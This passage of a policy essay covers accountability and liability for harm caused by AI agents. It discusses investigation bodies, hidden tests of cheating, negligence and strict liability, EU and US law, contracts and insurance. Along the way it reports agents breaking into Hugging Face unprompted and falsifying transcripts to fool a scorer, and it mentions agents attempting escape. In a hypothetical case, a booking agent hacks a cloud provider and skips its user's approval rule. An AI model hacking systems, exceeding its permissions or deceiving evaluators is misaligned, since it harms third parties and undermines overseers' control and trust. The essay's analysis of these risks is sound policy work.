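An independent body modelled on air-crash investigators would face several difficulties. Plane crashes are rare and obvious, whereas OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations and is still searching. The body would have to choose a few serious cases and study the rest statistically. Flight recorders are much harder to tamper with than the transcripts in the Hugging Face case, about 7% of which contained false entries the agents had made while practising how to fool the scorer. A full public report on a break-in could teach others how to repeat it, so the body would have to withhold some technical details, which companies could use as an excuse to withhold more. These difficulties are reasons to design the body carefully, but investigations that companies control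 face them just as much.

### Fewer attempts or better walls

The number of incidents that companies report is a poor measure of outside review, because effective review would make companies look harder and report more. OpenAI, for example, found the Medicare break-in only by going back through its records.

A better test would count agents' attempts to cheat. An outside group could write 2,000 tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, keep them hidden from the company, and put them in sealed copies of its systems. Each task would include a tempting way to cheat that would not work. Suppose 60 agents try to cheat before an outside review and 30 do so after the company has carried out the recommendations. Chance would rarely produce such a large drop if the agents acted independently, so the group would have to keep them from finding one another.

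The company might have improved without any review, though. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. That drop came from changing the models' working conditions, so it isn't evidence about the effect of outside review. To measure that effect, a regulator could draw lots to decide which developers to review this year and which next year, and give all of them the hidden tasks at the same times. If attempts fell by half at the reviewed companies and by a tenth at the others, the regulator could credit the review with some of the improvement. With only a handful of developers, the regulator would need several rounds to be reasonably sure.

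The agents might also recognise the tasks as tests, so the group should hide some of them in ordinary work. It should record escape attempts separately from successful escapes. If escapes stopped after the review but just as many agents still tried to get out, the company would have improved its containment without changing how the agents behave.

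## Who should bear the loss when an agent causes harm?

Investigators can show how an agent caused a loss without deciding who should pay for it. Anyone who thinks only people and organisations can answer for an agent still has to choose among the developer, the deployer and the user. Those who want a standard for the agent's conduct have to say whether a company should pay even if it took every reasonable precaution. If it shouldn't, the victim bears the loss, as people who believe in responsibility gaps expect. An agent with its own capital could pay, but somebody would have to provide that capital.

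### A booking at midnight

IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) applies the law to a hypothetical case. The paper records discussions among more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community, including employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta.

In the case, Company Y sells a personal assistant that operates a computer much as a person would. Another company developed the model, and a third supplies the software that carries out its clicks. Y's terms forbid illegal uses, warn that the agent may act unexpectedly, and make users responsible for what it does. A user called Alice lets the agent open an online document, stored by the cloud provider Z, that contains her phone number and card details. With each new task, she tells the agent to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact that she has not already approved.

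Alice asks her agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. The agent needs a document stored on Z's servers, but Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks in to get it. The hack prolongs Z's downtime and makes other people's documents public, and some of those people lose money to identity thieves. The agent's written reasoning shows that it considered the hack a high-impact action and would normally have asked Alice first, but it expected her to be asleep and the class to fill up. Z and the people whose data leaked want compensation.

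### If somebody has to be careless

In negligence law, a claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a foreseeable kind of loss.

Z could have trouble with the first step, which is showing that Y owed Z a duty of care. The group generally agreed that harm to Z was foreseeable, but Singapore law also requires a close enough relationship between the parties, and Z may have had no dealings with Y. If Y owes Z a duty, it might owe one to everyone. A possible answer is that companies sell these products for large-scale use, and people already expect those companies to fix security weaknesses.

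The group considered what each party controlled to decide who had been careless. The developer could have trained the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, and disclosed where that training was unreliable. Y could have tested the agent for illegal behaviour and built in approval steps. The clicking software worked as intended, although its maker could have blocked websites known to be harmful. Alice gave a sensible instruction and could hardly have watched the agent all night. The group assumed that Z's security met industry standards. The hack may therefore have happened even though everyone took reasonable care.

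Causation is also hard to prove. The agent's written reasoning suggests that it would also have ignored a better instruction from Alice, but such reasoning does not always accurately explain why a model acted. Separating the effects of the training, Y's design and Alice's request would take experts, time and evidence that the defendants hold.

The last difficulty is foreseeability. The law generally requires a defendant to foresee the type of harm, but not the way it comes about. In IMDA's example, a trading agent steals from other users' accounts. Its deployer might not have expected theft but should have expected that the agent could lose people money. A court could reason similarly about Z's losses, or it could decide that hacking is too extreme an escalation from booking a class. Some members of the group argued that everyone knows agents are unpredictable and has therefore accepted the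 risk. This argument goes too far if it makes every imaginable harm foreseeable. Still, now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face, a developer can hardly say that nobody could have imagined an agent hacking a company without instructions.

An agent can also cause a loss by making a terrible deal, without harming anyone's property. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange had failed to update its security credentials, so a customer's trading program sold Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange reversed the trades, arguing that they were a mistake. It lost because the majority of the court considered what the program's author knew when writing it, and the author had not known of any mistake. The minority's test was whether any reasonable trader would have recognised the price as an error. The majority's test is hard to apply to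 a language model, because its programmers may not have contemplated its choices. The minority's test would help the electronics company whose AI system put an 85% discount on a leading product, but it would leave buyers and sellers less certain which deals were final.

### If nobody has to be careless

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused whether or not it was careless. The classic English case is *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which a landowner's reservoir burst and flooded a neighbour's mine. Some members of IMDA's group compared an agent's unexpected behaviour to the escaping water, but others didn't want to class agents as dangerous things.

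The law could let Z claim the full amount from any of several parties, such as the developer or Y, and leave them to divide the cost according to how much control each had. Or it could require one company to pay Z first and let that company recover what it can from the others. Either way, Z would not have to work out whose mistake it was.

Critics in the group worried that companies would face unlimited claims, since an agent's harm can spread widely, and that some would stay out of the market. They also objected that strict liability treats careful and careless companies alike. That is true within a single lawsuit, but a careful company should have fewer accidents to pay for. The fear of unlimited claims is more serious, and legislators could respond by capping damages, applying strict liability only to high-risk uses or sales to consumers, or limiting how far liability extends. For example,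 a rule that stopped at the first victim might compensate Z but not the people whose data leaked.

### When a precaution is worth its price

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. Let *B* be the cost of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss. A company is careless if it omits the precaution when

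*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose Y could prevent hacks like the one on Z by spending $50,000 a year on an extra check. If the chance of such a hack is 1% a year and it would cost its victims $10 million, the expected loss is $100,000 a year. The check costs half as much, so Y was careless not to buy it.

This assumes that the check removes the whole risk. If it only halves the chance of harm, to 0.5%, it saves $50,000 a year on average. That is exactly what the check costs, so the formula gives no answer.

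The bigger problem is that nobody may know *P*. With these figures, the check is worthwhile if it prevents a risk of more than 0.5% a year. If experts' estimates range from 0.01% to 5%, the expected loss ranges from $1,000 to $500,000, and Y and Z can each find an expert to support them. Y's record won't settle the dispute, because by the rule of three Y would need about 600 years without a hack to show that the risk was below 0.5%. Y could combine its record with those of similar companies, but if they all use the same model, their records are not independent.

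Under negligence, uncertainty about *P* helps Y because Z has the burden of proof. Under strict liability, the court doesn't need to know *P*. Y still needs to estimate it to decide which precautions to buy, but Y has the test results and the logs, and it loses money if it estimates badly.

The two rules also differ when Y has been careful. Suppose the check costs $50,000 a year and cuts the risk from 1% to 0.2%, which reduces the expected loss by $80,000 a year. Y has to buy the check, but an expected loss of $20,000 a year remains. The victims bear that loss under negligence, while Y bears it under strict liability. If Y earns only $15,000 a year from the agent after other costs, strict liability will lead Y to withdraw it. Withdrawal is the right result if that $15,000 is the agent's only benefit, but a mistake if the agent also brings large benefits to people who don't pay for it.

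Suing over a defective product does not always avoid this calculation. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that influential American guidance from 1998 adopted a test for design defects that weighs risk against usefulness, much like negligence. A court would probably treat most of an agent's faults as design defects, because every copy of the agent shares them.

### Developer, deployer or user

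The best argument for making developers pay is that only they can change the model. Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, points out that if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would have been liable even if it had hired and trained that person carefully. The law does not treat an agent as an employee. Even if it did, employers usually aren't liable for harm workers cause while pursuing their own aims. In Weil's example, a nightclub is liable if its bouncer is too rough at the door, but not if he leaves his post to assault a romantic rival. A model pursuing a goal it picked up by accident in training would be more like the bouncer who leaves his post. Weil therefore wants developers of the most advanced models to be strictly liable, like people who keep wild animals.

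The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has drafted a narrower bill. It would make developers of the most powerful systems strictly liable only for catastrophes, such as those causing at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, so Z would get nothing from it. The institute's second draft (Future of Life Institute, 2026) would treat the developer as the manufacturer of a product and let victims claim from distributors and deployers too.

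The main objection to holding developers liable is that the developer of a general-purpose model can't see what its customers connect it to. Hyperdimensional also warns that lawsuits could halt the growth of American software, which it says has largely avoided them so far. That may be true of open-ended liability for every small loss, but it is a weaker objection to a rule limited to catastrophes. Even such a rule, though, could make developers more reluctant to publish models that anyone can download and modify.

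Deployers decide what an agent may do. SC Media's *Humans are the real AI risk* argues that a company that gives an agent unrestricted access to its databases, with no approvals or monitoring, has made a business decision and its executives should bear the consequences. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II* describes how the law of agency could lead to the same result. A company can authorise an agent expressly, through its settings, or by repeatedly letting it do something. It may also be bound if customers reasonably believe the agent speaks for it, or if it knowingly keeps the benefit of an act it never authorised. If the refund agent had wrongly kept €180 and the retailer refused to return it after learning of the mistake, the retailer could hardly say the agent had exceeded its authority.

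Many deployers can do little to test or repair the model they use, and some may not know which agents acted for them. Srinivasan (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI is Outpacing the Liability Frameworks Built for Single-Agent Systems*, describes one company's agent passing work to another company's agent, which calls on a third. No person chose that combination, and the harm may come from the way the three interact. She wants lawmakers to act before courts have to improvise, by requiring records that can trace such exchanges.

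Users choose the task and benefit from it, which is one reason to charge them for the harm. If someone else always pays, they have less reason to be careful, and the die-roll experiments showed how readily people set a vague goal and let a machine cheat for them. This justifies making a user pay if she orders the harm or ignores a clear warning. Alice did neither, has no way to inspect the model, and probably can't afford to repair Z's business.

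In her case, it would make most sense for Y to pay Z first. Y chose the model, designed the assistant and profited from selling it, and it could prove more easily than Z that the developer was partly at fault. This works only if Y has enough money.

### The law in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, and it now counts software as a product. It covers products put on the market from 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules still apply to earlier ones. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. A product, including an AI agent, isn't defective merely because a better one exists.

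The directive makes claims easier to prove. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link, or both when technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer might try this defence after an agent does something entirely new, although individual countries may restrict it.

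Yet the directive would do little for the victims in IMDA's case if it happened in Europe. It compensates only natural persons, so Z has no claim. It covers death, injury, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of private data. The agent exposed data without destroying it, so the directive probably doesn't cover the money people lost to identity thieves, though they could still rely on data protection law. It doesn't cover the €180 refund either. The directive also excludes free, open-source software developed outside a business, which could exempt the volunteers behind a project like OpenClaw.

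### The law in America

California's AB 316, now *Civil Code section 1714.46*, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under it, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records that the Assembly gave its final approval by 78 votes to 0, though the technology industry group TechNet and the state's chamber of commerce opposed the bill.

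The law rules out one defense, but it does not make anyone liable. A defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that someone else was more at fault. In California, Y could not defend itself by saying that the agent hacked Z by itself, but it could make the very similar argument that nobody could have foreseen a booking assistant hacking a cloud provider. If several companies' agents contributed to the harm, as in Srinivasan's example, the law does not determine which company should pay.

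Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It deals only with hacking. According to MeriTalk, it has a separate test for each party:

- An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss.
- A developer would be liable, in criminal as well as civil law, if it knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

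The operator's test could refer to the operator's recklessness or the agent's. An agent can't be reckless in the usual legal sense, which requires awareness of a risk. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley says users would be liable if they deploy agents "in a reckless way". On that reading, Alice is not liable, because she told the agent to ask first. If the agent's recklessness counts, she might be liable for having run it.

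The test for developers is essentially negligence, with prison as a possible penalty. OpenAI plainly knew that its models could hack, because it was testing whether they could, so a case like Hugging Face would depend on whether OpenAI's safeguards were reasonable. Courts would again have to apply the Hand formula without knowing *P*. The bill's prospects are uncertain. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that Hawley's approach puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, which prefer voluntary commitments.

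### Passing the bill along

Whatever legislators decide, companies can move much of the loss by contract. Anthropic's terms, apparently the version for individual users, include the words "You are responsible for all Inputs you submit to our Services and all Actions". "Actions" are what its model Claude does for the user, and "all" seems broad enough to include something the user had told Claude not to do. Dickinson Wright describes business terms that do much the same to a retailer by making the customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

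A contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it, so a customer's agreement with a developer can't stop an injured third party from suing the developer. Under the European directive, no contract can take away an injured person's claim. But a developer that has to compensate a victim may have a contract requiring its customer to reimburse it. A law that places the loss on developers may therefore leave their customers bearing it, and developers would then have less reason to improve their models.

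Such contracts can be fair between equals. A company might accept more risk in exchange for a lower price or some protection. In IMDA's example, a firm's agents buy goods all week but a person reviews the purchases only once a week, so the firm negotiates a right to cancel within seven days. Consumers and small businesses can't usually negotiate like this. SC Media proposes barring both sellers and deployers from disclaiming responsibility for all foreseeable harm, which seems a sensible minimum.

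### Compulsory insurance

Liability has little effect on a company that can't pay. Suppose a company has only $2 million and faces a 1% chance each year of a hack that would cost its victims $10 million. If the hack happens, the company goes bankrupt and the victims lose the other $8 million. The risk therefore costs the company only $20,000 a year on average, so it saves money by not buying a $50,000 yearly check that would prevent the hack.

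Compulsory insurance could solve both problems. If Y had to hold $10 million of cover, the victims would get their money. If the check cuts the risk to 0.2%, an insurer charging the expected loss would charge $100,000 a year without the check and $20,000 with it. The check would then save Y more than it costs. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports on a Washington discussion of a scheme like the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents, which requires reactor owners to buy private insurance and, after a very large accident, to all contribute to a shared fund, up to a limit.

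However, the insurer also has to estimate *P*, and copies of one model can fail together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies for $1 million each, and every company has a 1% chance of a full claim in any year. If the failures are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million a year, and rarely more than $20 million. If all the companies use the same model and always fail together, it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is the same, but the insurer needs about fifty times as much money available in the second case.

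This helps to explain why some insurers exclude AI-related harm from ordinary liability policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A retailer may therefore need to check whether its general policy covers the refund agent. If legislators required insurance while insurers were excluding the risk, companies could be unable to deploy agents legally, so the scheme might need a public backstop or a cap.

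### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, who compared an agent with a Pomeranian, developed the idea further with Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard. They sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can answer for them. According to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, the categories come from medieval English law, under which owners answered for their dogs, people put up with foxes, and the authorities had wolves killed.

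| | Somebody answers for it | Nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Pomeranian, such as a city's chatbot for small businesses | Fox, such as a free model that thousands of people have modified |
| High risk | Pit bull, such as a system that ranks emergency patients | Wolf, such as agents that earn money and create more agents |

New York's chatbot told business owners that they could legally take a cut of their workers' tips. If AI agents are compared to dogs, this one is a Pomeranian, and the city should correct it and pay for any harm. Agents comparable to pit bulls need closer regulation, and the group wants to keep those comparable to wolves away from anything dangerous. Weinstock suggests digital "dog tags" that identify an agent's owner and permissions. He also proposes funds, paid for by the industry or the government, to cover harm by untraceable agents.

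The scheme usefully separates the problem of missing owners, which dog tags and funds address, from the problem of danger, which strict liability and insurance address. But an agent doesn't always stay in its category. Y sold Alice an agent for restaurant bookings, which looked like a Pomeranian but turned out to be able to hack a cloud provider. A regulator should therefore classify an agent by what it can do with its permissions, rather than by the job it is advertised for. In this scheme, the agents in the Hugging Face attack were escaped pit bulls. The magazine seems wrong to describe the attack as a version of the wolf scenario, because OpenAI admitted responsibility within days and could afford to pay.

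### What would decide the matter

American courts have so far mostly decided that claims may go ahead. Dickinson Wright cites two rulings, neither of which decided who should finally pay. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a judge let product liability claims against a chatbot company continue. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the court allowed a job applicant to argue that the seller of a screening tool acted as the employers' agent.

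A lawsuit by the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, which accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer fraud law, could go further. OpenAI is contesting it. A final judgment could show whether a law written for human hackers covers a company that did not order the hacking. Negligence law needs a different test case, in which a company proves that it took every customary precaution and the court must decide whether an agent's unrequested hacking was still foreseeable. If it was, ordinary negligence law may be enough for most victims, but if it wasn't, the case for strict liability becomes much stronger. In Europe, the first important ruling would be on whether a developer can claim that an agent's new kind of misbehaviour was undiscoverable. The Commission must publish higher-court judgments in a free database, so lawyers elsewhere will be able to follow them.

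Rulings can't show who is best able to prevent losses. To find out, insurers would need to record the model, the agent's permissions, the number of actions and the cost of each failure. Suppose they found these average losses per million actions.

| | No approval needed | Person approves risky actions |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | $4,000 | $800 |
| Model B | $3,000 | $600 |

Requiring approval cuts losses by 80%, while changing the model cuts them by only 25%. If approval is also reasonably cheap, this is a reason to charge deployers for losses, because they decide whether to require it. If the better model had accounted for most of the reduction, that would be a reason to charge developers instead. Companies that require approval may be more careful in other ways, so insurers should compare losses at the same company before and after it introduces approval.
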